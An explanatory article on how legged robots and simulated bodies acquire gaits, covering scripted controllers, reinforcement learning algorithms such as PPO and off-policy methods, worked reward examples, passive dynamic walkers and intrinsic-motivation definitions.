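# How robots and simulated agents learn to walk from rewards and internal drives

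## Scripted walking, learned walking and internal drives

Legged robots and simulated bodies move using a gait, a repeating pattern of leg movements such as a walk, a trot or a hop. Engineers produce gaits in two main ways. In a scripted controller, people specify the leg movements or the rules that generate them. In reinforcement learning, a program tries motor commands, receives a number called a reward at each time step, and changes over many attempts to increase its total reward. People nearly always write the reward, but they don't write the sequence of leg movements.

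Researchers usually give the agent, the learning program that controls the body, a task reward. This measures success at something a person wants done, such as moving forward at a set speed. Some researchers instead use an internal drive, a reward that depends on the agent's own sensing, predictions or control and not on a task. Research papers call this an intrinsic reward or intrinsic motivation.

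Scripted walking is older than learned walking. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) traces the field from General Electric's hydraulic Walking Truck, which needed a human operator, through a six-legged machine at Ohio State University in the late 1970s, to Honda's P2, the first self-contained two-legged robot to walk under the control of an onboard computer. Researchers have also applied reinforcement learning to legged robots for decades, but it made walking much more robust only recently, first on four-legged robots. Researchers now commonly train walking programs entirely in simulation.

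### Why walking is hard to program

A factory arm has a fixed base and a motor at every joint, but a walking robot has no motor that moves its trunk directly. The trunk moves only because the feet push on the ground, and the ground can push back on a foot but cannot pull it. *Optimization-Based Control for Dynamic Legged Robots* (Wensing, Posa and colleagues, 2022) names these intermittent, one-way contacts as a main source of difficulty, along with the number of joints a controller must coordinate.

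Contact also complicates the equations of motion. If an engineer models the foot and the floor as rigid, the foot's velocity jumps the instant it lands, and the equations change then and again whenever the foot slips or lifts. A four-legged robot has 16 possible combinations of feet on and off the ground, so ten successive moments allow about a trillion sequences. Engineers commonly avoid searching through these sequences by choosing the order of contacts themselves, but Wensing and colleagues point out that the right order may be hard to guess.

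Walking robots also have to avoid falling. Early walking machines kept their centre of mass above the area enclosed by the feet on the ground, so they could stop at any point in a step without toppling. In faster gaits, the body tips for part of each step, and the next foot has to land in time to catch it. In the simplest pendulum model of a body whose mass sits 0.8 metres above the floor, once the body starts to fall, its lean doubles about every fifth of a second. A typical locomotion controller therefore issues new commands 50 to 200 times a second. According to Frey and colleagues, these commands have to determine where each foot goes, when it lifts, the order of the steps, how the legs coordinate, and how the body stays balanced.

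### What a scripted controller contains

*Biped Walking Pattern Generation by using Preview Control of Zero-Moment Point* (Kajita, Kanehiro and colleagues, 2003) described a method that became the most popular approach to two-legged walking, according to *Capture Steps* (2020). It starts from footholds and step timing that someone has already chosen. These determine a path along the floor for the zero-moment point, the point about which gravity and the body's acceleration together have no tipping effect. The supporting foot stays flat while that point is inside its sole, but the robot can fall if the motion drives the point to the edge.

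To connect the point with the motion of the body, Kajita and colleagues reduced the robot to a single mass moving at a constant height, like a cart running along a table with a small foot:

p = x − (z / g) · a

Here p is the position of the zero-moment point, x the horizontal position of the centre of mass, a its horizontal acceleration, z its height and g the acceleration due to gravity. With the centre of mass 0.814 metres high, a forward acceleration of 1 metre per second squared puts the zero-moment point about 8 centimetres behind the centre of mass. A cart near the edge of the table can keep the table upright for a while by accelerating hard enough.

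The formula gives the zero-moment point for a known body motion, but a walking controller has to find the body motion that produces a planned path of the point. When the robot changes its supporting foot, the zero-moment point must move quickly from the rear foot to the front one, and the body has to start moving before that happens. The program therefore uses the planned footsteps ahead to calculate the body's motion. A look-ahead of 1.6 seconds kept the point close to its planned path. With 0.8 seconds, the point strayed, though the motion remained stable. Finally, the program converts the body's path into joint angles.

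Kajita and colleagues tested the method on a simulated humanoid 154 centimetres tall and weighing 58 kilograms. Because the cart model leaves out most of the body, the zero-moment point missed its planned position by up to 2.3 centimetres in the walking direction. A second pass with a detailed model of the robot cut this error to 1.2 centimetres. The simulated robot then climbed a spiral staircase. People supplied the footholds, the timing, the balance criterion and the model of the body, and the method calculated the joint angles from these. The approach works well on flat ground while disturbances stay small.

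A central pattern generator is a simpler kind of script. In animals it is a neural circuit that produces rhythmic motor signals, and in robots it is usually a program that does the same, for example by swinging each hip along a sine wave. The engineer chooses the size, frequency and timing of the swings. A biped steps alternately when its legs are half a cycle apart, and a four-legged robot trots when the legs in each diagonal pair swing together. *Capture Steps* notes that this rhythm does not keep the robot balanced. Unless another part of the program intervenes, the rhythm continues unchanged as the robot falls. Central pattern generators were nonetheless the dominant approach among the humanoid teams at RoboCup, a robot football competition.

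Some learned controllers also include central pattern generators, because a ready-made rhythm makes the reward easier to design. A person has then designed part of the robot's gait.

### Learning from reward

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course, sets out the small vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment. A robot only ever has an *observation*, a partial description made up of readings such as joint angles, joint velocities and the tilt of the trunk. It may have no reading for how slippery the floor is. Writers often use "state" for both.

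An *action* is what the agent does at one time step. For a walking robot, it is typically a list of target positions, one per joint, which a faster motor controller turns into torques. The *policy* is the learned function from observations to actions. It is usually a neural network, and the networks used for walking are small, with fewer than 10 million adjustable numbers according to Frey and colleagues. Many policies include some randomness, so the agent tries slightly different actions in response to the same observation and can learn by trial and error. In this scheme, the robot's legs and motors count as part of the environment, since the policy controls only the commands it sends them.

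The *reward* is one number per time step. Training aims at a large total over time, and the usual total gives less weight to later rewards:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a robot earns reward for forward speed, and compare two ways of spending three time steps. A lunge earns 2 at once, after which the robot lies on the floor and earns 0 and 0. A steady step earns 1, 1 and 1. With γ = 0.9 the totals are:

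- lunge: 2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 0 = 2
- steady step: 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 1 = 2.71

The steady step has the higher total. With γ = 0.5, its total drops to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, which is less than the lunge's. The person who sets the discount factor therefore influences which kind of movement scores higher, even without changing the reward.

Discounting also keeps the total reward finite. Without it, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to infinity, and infinite totals can't be used to compare policies. With γ = 0.99, the same rewards add up to 100. At 50 steps a second, a reward two seconds away still has about 37% of its full weight, so a stumble can count against the action that caused it.

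Chance affects both the actions and their results, so the aim is to find the policy with the highest average total reward. The formula contains no footholds, step timing or balance criterion. Staying upright matters only if a fallen robot receives less reward, or if someone has added a reward term for being upright.

### Three meanings of "internally generated"

The formula also doesn't specify where the rewards come from. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, observe that most learning algorithms assume nothing about the reward, except perhaps that it is bounded. Internal drives are possible because the reward can depend on the contents of the agent's memory or the errors of a predictor inside the learning program, as well as on events in the world.

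People often call such drives "internally generated", which can mean that the agent computes the reward from its own sensors, that the reward does not depend on any task, or that no designer chose it.

Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is Intrinsic Motivation?*, warned against confusing internal rewards with intrinsic ones, because "internal" describes where a reward arises and "intrinsic" describes what kind of reward it is. Their follow-up paper, *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, illustrates the difference with homework. A child who works to avoid parental punishment has an external and extrinsic motive. A child who works because good marks may lead to a dream job has an internal motive, but it is still extrinsic because the homework serves a separate end. A child who enjoys the problems has an internal and intrinsic motive.

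A walking robot can estimate its forward speed from the sensors in its joints and trunk and use the estimate as its reward. Although the robot calculates this reward on board, it is an ordinary task reward chosen by a person. Barto and colleagues argue that *all* reward signals arise inside the agent, even in animals, where the pleasure of eating depends on hunger as much as on food. On that view, the location of the signal can't distinguish one kind of reward from another. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, says the word "intrinsic" misleadingly suggests "internal" and keeps it only out of tradition. For robots, Baldassarre instead distinguishes accomplishing the user's goals from acquiring knowledge and skills that may become useful later.

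Under Oudeyer and Kaplan's own, more formal test, an intrinsic reward must come from comparing pieces of information with each other, regardless of what they mean. A reward for surprising sensor readings passes because the calculation is the same whether a channel carries temperature, colour or the angle of a knee. A reward for finding food or keeping a battery charged fails because someone has to specify which channel carries information about food or charge. Barto and colleagues see a continuum rather than a sharp line, with rewards differing in how directly the behaviour they encourage contributes to evolutionary success.

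A reward can pass this test and come entirely from the agent's own sensors, yet still be a designer's choice. Jürgen Schmidhuber, for example, devised an early version of curiosity that specifies no task and rewards an agent for improving its predictions. Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues (2021), in *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, gave a small rolling robot a drive to maximise predictive information, a measure of how much its past sensor readings reveal about its future ones. The measure is low for a robot that sits still, because there is hardly anything to predict, and for one that jerks about at random, because the past is no guide. It is high when the readings are both varied and predictable. Although the robot computes this measure from its own sensor readings, Scheunemann and colleagues concede that people usually put such drives into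 robots, and that the drives are "thus actually extrinsic".

Barto and colleagues partly removed the designer from the choice of reward by using a search program. Their simulated creature lived on a grid of 36 squares with two boxes that could hold food. The program tried 54,000 candidate reward functions, let creatures learn under each, and scored each candidate by how much food the creatures ate over a lifetime. People still wrote the scoring rule and set the range of candidates. How much this matters to the claim that designers impose a machine's goals is a separate dispute, which vocabulary alone cannot settle.

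### The kinds of signal

Experiments on learned walking use four broad kinds of reward, including task rewards, curiosity rewards and rewards for skill variety. A task reward directly encourages movement, most often by scoring how well the agent matches a commanded speed. Curiosity rewards the agent either for encountering things it predicts badly or for getting better at predicting them, and the second form stops once there is nothing left to learn. Rewards for skill variety encourage a single policy to behave in recognisably different ways when given different values of an extra input, so one value might produce walking forwards and another rolling over.

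The remaining kind of drive depends on the body's dynamics, meaning the way the body's movements and sensor readings affect each other over time. Examples are predictive information and empowerment, which measures how much influence an agent's actions have over what it will sense later. Neither is defined in terms of legs or walking. The behavior such a drive produces depends heavily on the body it runs in, a point that *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) makes about intrinsic motivation in general. The same formula can yield quite different movements in a rolling robot and a four-legged one.

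## How trial and error turns a reward into a gait

The learning program uses task rewards and internal drives in the same loop. It runs the current policy, records what happened, estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than usual, and adjusts the policy to make the better actions more likely. If the reward favours moving forward, movements that keep the body from falling and carry it forward become more likely.

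### Random movements and recorded steps

A new policy moves more or less at random. For each joint, the network outputs a target angle and a spread, and the program draws the command from a bell curve with that centre and width. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, initially centred these curves on each robot's default posture, so the first movements were random twitches around a standing position. They found that learning was faster and more stable with a narrow initial spread than with a wide one, which scattered the commands almost evenly across each joint's range.

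After each command, the program records a *transition*, which is the observation, the action, the reward and the next observation. Simulation can produce many transitions quickly. In the standard set-up that Sabatini and colleagues used for comparison, 8,192 simulated copies of a robot each take 24 steps, or 0.48 seconds of movement, before the policy changes. Each round yields 196,608 transitions, and a single robot would need about 36 days of movement to match the full 800 rounds.

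### Estimating future reward

The immediate reward is a poor guide to which actions were good. A robot that puts a foot down badly may keep earning full reward for several steps before it falls. Researchers call the difficulty of identifying which earlier actions led to a later result the credit assignment problem. The usual remedy is a second neural network, the *critic*, which estimates the total discounted reward that will follow from a given state. The program improves the critic by comparing its estimates with the rewards that followed. The policy is called the *actor*, and methods that train both networks are called *actor-critic* methods.

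If V is the critic's estimate, each transition gives an error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state before the action, s′ the state after it, r the reward and γ the discount factor. A positive δ means that the step went better than the critic had estimated. Later errors matter too, because the effects of an action can take time to appear. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combined them into one score for each action, an estimate of its *advantage* over what the policy usually does:

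A = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

The number λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how much the later errors count. At λ = 0, the score uses one real reward and otherwise relies on the critic, so any mistakes in the critic affect the score. At λ = 1, the score uses all the later rewards, so it also includes the chance effects of all the later actions. A simulated biped learned best with λ between 0.96 and 0.99, and it had a fast, stable gait after 5.8 days of simulated experience.

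### How a fall counts against an earlier action

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every time step it stays upright, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. If it never falls, its discounted total is 100. Now suppose it places a foot so badly that it can't avoid falling, but takes another 20 time steps (0.4 seconds) to hit the floor, which ends the attempt.

If the critic at first gives every upright posture the value 100, even those from which the robot can no longer avoid falling, all the errors are zero until the last step. There the robot earns 1 and loses all its future reward, so the error is 1 + 0 − 100 = −99. The bad foot placement came 20 steps earlier, so its score includes this error with a weight of (0.99 × 0.95)²⁰, or about 0.29, and comes to about −29. The movements just before the fall score far worse, even though they could not have prevented it.

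After more falls, the critic's estimate for the doomed posture drops to about 18, the discounted value of the 20 rewards still to come. The error now appears as soon as the foot lands:

1 + 0.99 × 18.2 − 100 ≈ −81

The later errors are zero because the critic's estimates already account for the fall, so the foot placement scores −81 and the movements after it, which can't prevent the fall, score 0. Schulman and colleagues describe this as the benefit of an accurate critic, which turns a delayed effect into an immediate one.

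The example relies on a *termination condition*, a rule written by people that ends a training attempt early. This rule accounts for much of the reward a robot loses by falling. In the 2015 biped experiments, an attempt ended when the centre of mass dropped below 0.8 metres, and the robot received a bonus of 0.2 for every step before that. Without the bonus, the penalties for effort and hard impacts might have made a quick fall score highest.

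Attempts in simulation also end when time runs out. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots with a limit of 20 seconds per attempt. If a robot was still walking at 20 seconds, their program added the critic's estimate of the reward the robot would have gone on to earn. Treating the time-out like a fall would have made good walking appear to end in a sudden loss that the critic could not predict. Rudin and colleagues also found that learning was worse when each robot supplied fewer than 25 consecutive steps per round. They attributed this to the advantage calculation, which needs rewards from several steps in a row.

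### Making better actions more likely

Once each action has an advantage, the program can calculate how to change the policy. The policy-gradient formula is:

∇J = average of [ A · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

J is the expected total reward, and π(a | s) is how likely the policy is to choose action a in state s. The gradient, ∇, is the direction of change in the network's adjustable numbers that increases a quantity fastest, so ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes the recorded action more likely. Multiplying it by the advantage keeps that direction if the advantage is positive and reverses it if the advantage is negative.

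For example, suppose the policy draws a knee command from a bell curve centred on 0.30 radians with a spread of 0.10, and the draw is 0.40. The gradient with respect to the centre is (0.40 − 0.30) / 0.10² = 10. The program multiplies this gradient by the action's advantage and by a step size of 0.001, then adds the result to the centre. An advantage of 2 shifts the centre by 0.02, to 0.32, and an advantage of −2 shifts it to 0.28. The program needs no example of a correct step and no equation for the leg. In practice it averages over many thousands of transitions, because the advantage estimate for any single action is noisy.

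Large changes are risky because the recorded transitions describe the behaviour of the old policy. Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, limits them. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, defined a ratio q, the likelihood of an action under the new policy divided by its likelihood under the old one, and had the program maximise:

average of min( q · A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

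The clip function replaces any q outside the range with the nearest limit, and ε is usually 0.2. In the knee example, moving the centre from 0.30 to 0.32 makes the 0.40 command about 1.2 times as likely. If the advantage is positive, moving the centre further does not raise the formula's value. If the advantage is negative, the limit is a ratio of 0.8, which the policy reaches when the centre moves to about 0.28. When an update moves a ratio the wrong way, for example by making a good action less likely, the formula still counts the full loss.

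With this limit, the program can go through the same batch several times, commonly five, before discarding it and collecting another. Schulman and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated control tasks, scoring a random policy as 0 and the best result on each task as 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2. Without any limit it was −0.39, because the policy became much worse than random on one task. Even with clipping, the ratio can move past the limit, as the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out. All states share one network, so an update prompted by some transitions can also change the ratio for others.

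### Learning from old experience

PPO discards its data because the policy-gradient formula averages over actions that the current policy would choose. *Off-policy* methods can keep old data. Their critic estimates the value of a state and an action together, written Q(s, a), and the program moves that estimate towards a target:

r + γQ(s′, a′)

The program stores transitions in a *replay buffer*, which in *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) holds up to 10 million. Each transition records that action a in state s led to reward r and state s′, which remains true however much the policy has changed since. Only the next action, a′, depends on the policy, so the program draws it from the current one. The program then adjusts the policy towards actions with higher Q estimates.

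Here too, the effect of a fall spreads back to earlier actions. The fall lowers the estimate for the last action before it, which lowers the target for the action before that, and so on. In the simplest version, each round of updates carries this effect back one step. Sabatini and colleagues used targets that spanned five steps because the one-step version was too slow and noisy on rough terrain.

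In this approach, the critic learns partly from its own estimates, so its errors can compound. Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used off-policy method, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to counter overestimation. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) also added a bonus for varying the policy's actions, which prolongs exploration.

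PPO has been the standard choice for legged robots, but several groups have recently matched or beaten it with off-policy methods. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used thousands of parallel simulations to train two humanoids faster than PPO, in 15 minutes of computing on one graphics card. Kim and colleagues also reported faster training than PPO on humanoids, but only similar performance on simpler bodies such as four-legged robots. Sabatini and colleagues matched PPO's rewards or did better on seven robots, but needed more computing time. Sabatini and colleagues kept the reward functions other researchers had designed for PPO, whereas Seo and colleagues wrote a simpler one, so the speed results can't be compared directly.

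### STRIDE, a complete example

Off-policy learning is most attractive when experience is scarce, as it is for a single physical robot. In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) designed a method for that situation and tested it in simulation on the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, the two humanoids that Seo and colleagues trained. The policy sets target angles for 12 leg joints 50 times a second. Its inputs are the joint angles and speeds, its previous action, the commanded speed, two quantities derived from that command, and readings from an inertial measurement unit, a sensor in the body that measures acceleration, rotation and the direction of gravity.

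Most walking rewards compare the robot's speed with a command. A robot can't measure its speed directly, however, and has to rely on external cameras or a carefully calibrated estimate. STRIDE's reward uses acceleration instead. The program adds up the measured accelerations to estimate the speed, then compares the estimate with a reference speed that rises gradually towards the command. From the gap, it calculates a goal acceleration, which grows if the robot is far below the reference or stays below it for long. The acceleration reward is:

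a(2g − a) / a_max²

In this formula a is the measured acceleration (not an action), g is the goal acceleration and a_max is the largest goal allowed, 0.75 metres per second squared. Because a walking body speeds up and slows down within every step, the program first smooths both a and g with a filter whose time constant is a quarter of a second. With g = 0.5, the reward is:

- 0 for standing still
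- about 0.37 for a = 0.3
- about 0.44 for a = 0.5, which matches the goal and is the maximum
- about −0.43 for a = 1.2, which overshoots it

The numerator is g² − (a − g)², which adds g² to a penalty for missing the goal. Without the g², standing still would score −0.44 and a perfect match would score 0. Adding it raises the score for standing still to 0, so the robot has to accelerate to earn more from this term.

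At a steady walking speed, the goal acceleration falls to about zero, and so does this reward. A second term, the hold reward, therefore encourages the robot to keep its estimated speed close to the reference speed. Once the reference speed reaches the commanded 0.5 metres per second, the hold reward is 1 for an exact match, about 0.85 for an error of 0.1 metres per second, and about 0.02 for standing still.

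Bohlinger and Peters also included regularisation terms, which shape the movement without naming a task. These discourage turning and abrupt changes in the commands, and they keep the trunk upright and the upper body near a set pose. Finally, each fall costs 2 points. The total for one time step is:

0.02 × (10 × acceleration reward + 5 × hold reward + regularisation terms) − 2 if the robot falls

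Steady walking at exactly the right speed earns 0.1 per time step before regularisation, so the fall penalty cancels 20 good time steps. A robot that falls halfway through a 12-second attempt loses more from the 300 time steps it misses, which are worth up to 30 points before discounting. The reward has no term for the feet, the length of a footstep or the order in which the legs move.

### What made STRIDE learn quickly

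STRIDE uses XQC, a variant of Soft Actor-Critic that makes the critic easier to train. *XQC* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2025) keeps the signals and weights inside the critic at a steady scale and replaces its single estimate with probabilities over 101 possible values. This limits how much one badly predicted transition can change the network. Across 55 simulated control tasks that used body-sensor readings, XQC was competitive with the best methods at learning from few samples, and it had about 4.5 times fewer parameters than the closest competing method.

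Bohlinger and Peters made the robot's joints stiff and well damped, so that the legs followed commands closely and each action had a more predictable effect. They also used the robot's left-right symmetry. Half the time, when the program takes a transition from the replay buffer, it swaps the data for the left and right legs and reverses the sideways readings, so that a step with one leg also provides practice for the other.

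Each run used one simulated robot, commanded to walk forward at 0.5 metres per second, and collected 250,000 transitions, or 83 minutes of experience. Bohlinger and Peters counted a robot as walking once it passed three consecutive checks in which its attempts averaged at least 500 of the possible 600 steps and its speed averaged at least 0.4 metres per second. They then repeated the training with parts of the method removed or changed. The table averages times over the runs that learned to walk and falls over all runs.

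| Training set-up | G1: runs that walked | G1: minutes | G1: falls | T1: runs that walked | T1: minutes | T1: falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2 of 2 | 13 | 443 | 2 of 2 | 13 | 437 |
| No mirroring | 2 of 2 | 21 | 646 | 2 of 2 | 18 | 583 |
| No mirroring, with ready-made rhythm | 2 of 2 | 20 | 628 | 2 of 2 | 18 | 579 |
| Softer joints | 4 of 4 | 22 | 689 | 2 of 2 | 66 | 2,567 |
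| Softer joints, no mirroring | 4 of 7 | 49 | 1,942 | 1 of 3 | 82 | 3,250 |
| Softer joints, no mirroring, twice as many updates | 2 of 2 | 30 | 855 | 2 of 2 | 53 | 2,108 |
| One policy for both robots | 2 of 2 | 60 | 1,760 | 0 of 2 | – | 3,792 |

With the full method, the robot learned to walk in every run after 12 to 14 minutes of samples, and with the final policies it walked at 0.48 metres per second without falling. Thirteen minutes is 39,000 transitions, about a fifth of what the PPO set-up described earlier collects in a single round, although PPO was used for a harder task, following varied commands over rough ground. The 12 to 14 minutes are one robot's experience, whereas the 15 minutes Seo and colleagues reported are computing time across thousands of simulated robots.

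The robots fell about 440 times in each run, or roughly once every two seconds until they could walk. Across the successful runs, 99% of the falls came before the robots could walk, so anything that sped up learning also reduced the number of falls.

With only two runs per robot, differences of a minute or two could easily be chance, but the gap between 13 and 66 minutes on the T1 is too wide to dismiss as chance. The T1's softer setting was much softer than the G1's, which may be why the change hurt the T1 more. The whole study took place in simulation, with an acceleration sensor free of noise and bias. On a physical robot, small sensor errors would build up in the speed estimate, and Bohlinger and Peters expect this to affect the hold reward.

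### Adding a ready-made rhythm

In one of these comparisons, Bohlinger and Peters gave some robots a central pattern generator, a scripted rhythm that moved the feet in alternation, so the policy only had to learn corrections to it. The idea follows earlier work on four-legged robots, including *CPG-RL* (2022) by Bellegarda and Ijspeert. All the robots in this comparison had stiff joints and trained without mirroring. The G1 took 20 minutes to learn with the rhythm and 21 without it, while the T1 took 18 minutes either way. The number of falls hardly changed.

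On this task, the policy learned to walk from the reward, the body and the simulated physics alone about as quickly as it learned to correct a stepping pattern that a person had written in advance. Robots passed the test by staying up and moving fast enough, so the results don't show whether the two groups walked in the same way.

A ready-made rhythm can make more difference on other robots and tasks. In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot ten times with a ready-made trot and ten times without. When the goal was to run forward as fast as possible, the robots with the trot never fell during training, but they reached only about 0.75 metres per second, compared with 1.5 for the robots that controlled their joints directly. When the goal was to move in random directions on command, the robots with the trot learned the task, while the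 others fell up to 30 times and barely learned it. The robots without the trot could learn it if training introduced the directions gradually, starting with walking backwards.

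## Where the gait comes from when nobody writes it

When nobody specifies how the legs should move, a robot's gait depends on its body, the ground it trains on, how much energy movement takes, and the terms of the reward. The body can have a large effect, and some machines even walk without a controller.

### Walking without a controller

*Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) describes a two-legged machine that walks down a gentle slope, powered only by gravity. It is essentially a set of stiff legs with curved feet and a hinge at the hip. McGeer started it by hand at the top of a ramp, and after a few steps it settled into a steady gait.

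To explain why, McGeer began with a rimless wagon wheel that rolls from spoke to spoke. The wheel loses energy each time a spoke hits the ground, so on a level floor it soon stops. On a slope, it also gains energy as it descends. A fast wheel loses more energy at each impact than it gains between impacts, while a slow wheel gains more than it loses, so both approach the same speed.

The walking machine does something similar with two legs. While one leg supports the body, the other swings forward like a pendulum and lands in time to take over. The swing time depends mainly on gravity, the leg's length and how its mass is distributed. So when the machine walks faster, it takes longer steps at nearly the same rhythm.

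On a slope that drops 2.5 centimetres per metre, the machine walked at 0.46 metres per second and took a step about every 0.63 seconds. McGeer calculated that a small change in its speed would shrink by 30% with each step, so about a sixth of it would remain after five steps. Nobody chose the speed, step length or rhythm directly. They follow from the steepness of the slope and the shape and weight of the legs, which a person designed.

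Later machines were less stable at rest or closer to the human form. Coleman and Ruina (1997), in *An Uncontrolled Toy That Can Walk But Cannot Stand Still*, built a two-legged toy that falls over in every standing position but stays up while walking downhill. Their simulations had not predicted this stability. Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001) built a passive walker with knees and swinging arms that walked at about 0.51 metres per second down a 3.1-degree slope.

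### Adding motors to a passive walker

A passive walker needs a slope to replace the energy it loses at each step. *Actuating a Simple 3D Passive Dynamic Walker* (Tedrake, Zhang and colleagues, 2004) describes a way to add motors to such a body. The robot is 44 centimetres tall, weighs 2.9 kilograms, and has two motors at each ankle and none at the hip. With its ankles held still, it walks down a ramp like a passive machine, but on a level floor it waddles from side to side until it stops.

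The robot then learned to walk on a level floor, with no simulation. In *Learning to Walk in 20 Minutes*, Tedrake, Zhang and Seung gave it a cost to minimise, which works like a reward with the sign reversed:

cost = ½ |x − x_d|²

Here x describes the robot's joint angles, tilt and speeds at the instant its left foot lands. The target, x_d, describes the same instant of the robot's own passive gait down a slope of 0.03 radians, or about 1.7 degrees. The program therefore trained the robot to reproduce on a level floor a gait that its body already produced on a ramp. It penalized the robot only at these landings, so it did not specify how the robot should move between them.

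The program used an actor-critic method, but at each footstep it randomly varied the policy's adjustable numbers instead of the individual commands. Within a minute, the robot was lifting its feet clear of the floor on nearly every step. Within 20 minutes, or about 960 steps, it had a robust gait.

Tedrake and colleagues had also written controllers for the robot by hand, which worked on a level floor but needed retuning for each new surface. The learned policy kept adjusting as the robot moved between tiles and carpet. It also recovered slightly faster from disturbances. The slowest-fading disturbance shrank to about 74% of its size with each step, compared with 78% to 80% for the hand-written controllers and 88% for passive walking on a ramp.

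The short training time depended on several simplifications. The policy had only 35 adjustable numbers and controlled only the sideways roll of the ankles, based on the body's roll angle and its rate of change. The two ankles used mirror-image commands, and a hand-written program restarted the robot from varied positions. The most important simplification was the robot's body, which could walk stably under many different policies.

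### The terms of a current reward

The robots in the more recent studies below have a motor at every leg joint, and their bodies were not built around a passive gait. The reward therefore has to do more to shape their movement. A typical modern example is the reward for MiNI-Q, a four-legged robot that weighs 270 grams and is about the size of a smartphone. Its eight joints can turn through full circles, so it can walk upside down as well as upright. Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong (2026), in *Around the World*, published all 18 terms of its reward, including these:

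| Term | What it measures | Weight | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | exp(−error² / 0.005) | +3.0 | Outcome |
| Turning speed | exp(−error² / 0.005) | +1.5 | Outcome |
| Foot air time | Time each foot spends in the air beyond 0.5 seconds | +1.2 | Manner of walking |
| Body angle | Whether the body's tilt is close to its target | +0.5 | Manner of walking |
| Foot slip | Speed of each foot while it touches the ground | −1.5 | Manner of walking |
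| Joint posture | Squared distance of each joint from a reference pose | −0.2 | Manner of walking |
| Torque | Sum of the squared motor torques | −10 | Effort |
| Change in commands | Squared difference from the previous command | −1.0 | Smoothness |

The forward-speed term is the main incentive to move. At a commanded speed of 0.15 metres per second, matching the speed exactly earns 3 points per time step, while standing still earns 0.03. An error of 0.037 metres per second, which is typical for the physical robot when upright, earns about 2.3. The term rewards any movement that produces the right speed, including sliding or hopping.

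Other terms make some of these movements less rewarding. The slip term subtracts 0.9 points if the robot shuffles with all four feet dragging at 0.15 metres per second. The air-time term rewards long swings, so a 0.7-second swing scores 0.24 points and a 0.4-second swing scores nothing. The torque term penalises any movement that needs large forces. Eight motors that each produce 0.1 newton metres reduce the score by 0.8 points in total.

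The posture terms are harder to classify. They describe how the robot should hold its body, but MiNI-Q's operator can command a posture, such as a crouch or a raised nose, while the robot walks, so for this robot posture is partly a task. When the robot is upside down, the program converts the reference pose into its inverted equivalent, so the same reward applies whichever way up it is.

The remaining terms include penalties for collisions, exceeding motor limits and repeatedly flipping over. None of the 18 terms specifies the order in which the legs move, yet the robot trots. The terms for air time, slip and posture may have helped produce the trot. Flores Alvarez and colleagues tested changes to the robot's inputs and training conditions, but they did not retrain it without those terms, so their results can't show how much the trot depends on them.

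### Simple rewards on varied ground

An earlier experiment used much simpler rewards and made the ground more varied instead. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, trained three simulated bodies on courses with hurdles, gaps, walls, ramps and low platforms. The program generated a new course for each attempt and gave the policy the height of the terrain ahead. For the four-legged body, the reward was:

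r = v + 0.05n − 0.01|u|²

Here v is forward speed, n is 1 when the body is upright and −1 when it is upside down, and |u|² measures motor effort. The four-legged body learned to jump across gaps and turn left or right around walls, although the reward had no term for jumping or turning. These movements raised its reward because they let it keep moving forward.

A two-legged body that could move only forwards, backwards, up and down learned to jump hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms. Its reward included a posture term that penalised it for holding its torso higher or lower than 1.2 metres above its feet. Crouching by 0.4 metres subtracted 0.4 points per time step, but moving forward at 1 metre per second added 10, so the body learned to crouch despite the penalty.

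The order of the obstacles also mattered. A policy can learn to clear a hurdle only if it sometimes does so by chance, which is very unlikely when every hurdle is tall. The policy for the two-legged body learned faster when the hurdles grew taller along the course than when high and low hurdles were mixed.

The results were less consistent for a humanoid with 21 motorised joints. Its gaits differed substantially between training runs with the same settings, and some looked odd. Some of the odd gaits also performed worse, which suggests that learning had stopped at a poor solution. Others performed equally well. A body with many joints can move forward in many ways, and a reward for speed does little to favour one over another.

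### Energy cost and the change from walk to trot

Energy cost can narrow the choice. Horses change gait as they speed up, and a long-standing explanation is that each gait uses the least energy over a certain range of speeds. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tested this idea on the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kilograms. Their reward at each time step was:

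r = 20·v* − 20·|v − v*| − (sideways speed)² − (turning speed)² − 0.04 × power

v is forward speed and v* is the target speed. Power is torque multiplied by joint speed, summed over the 12 motors. The first term is a bonus for staying up, and it exactly cancels the speed penalty for standing still. A motionless robot that uses no energy therefore scores zero, and it can score more only by getting closer to the target speed without using too much energy. During training, the robot first learned to stand still using little energy and only later to walk.

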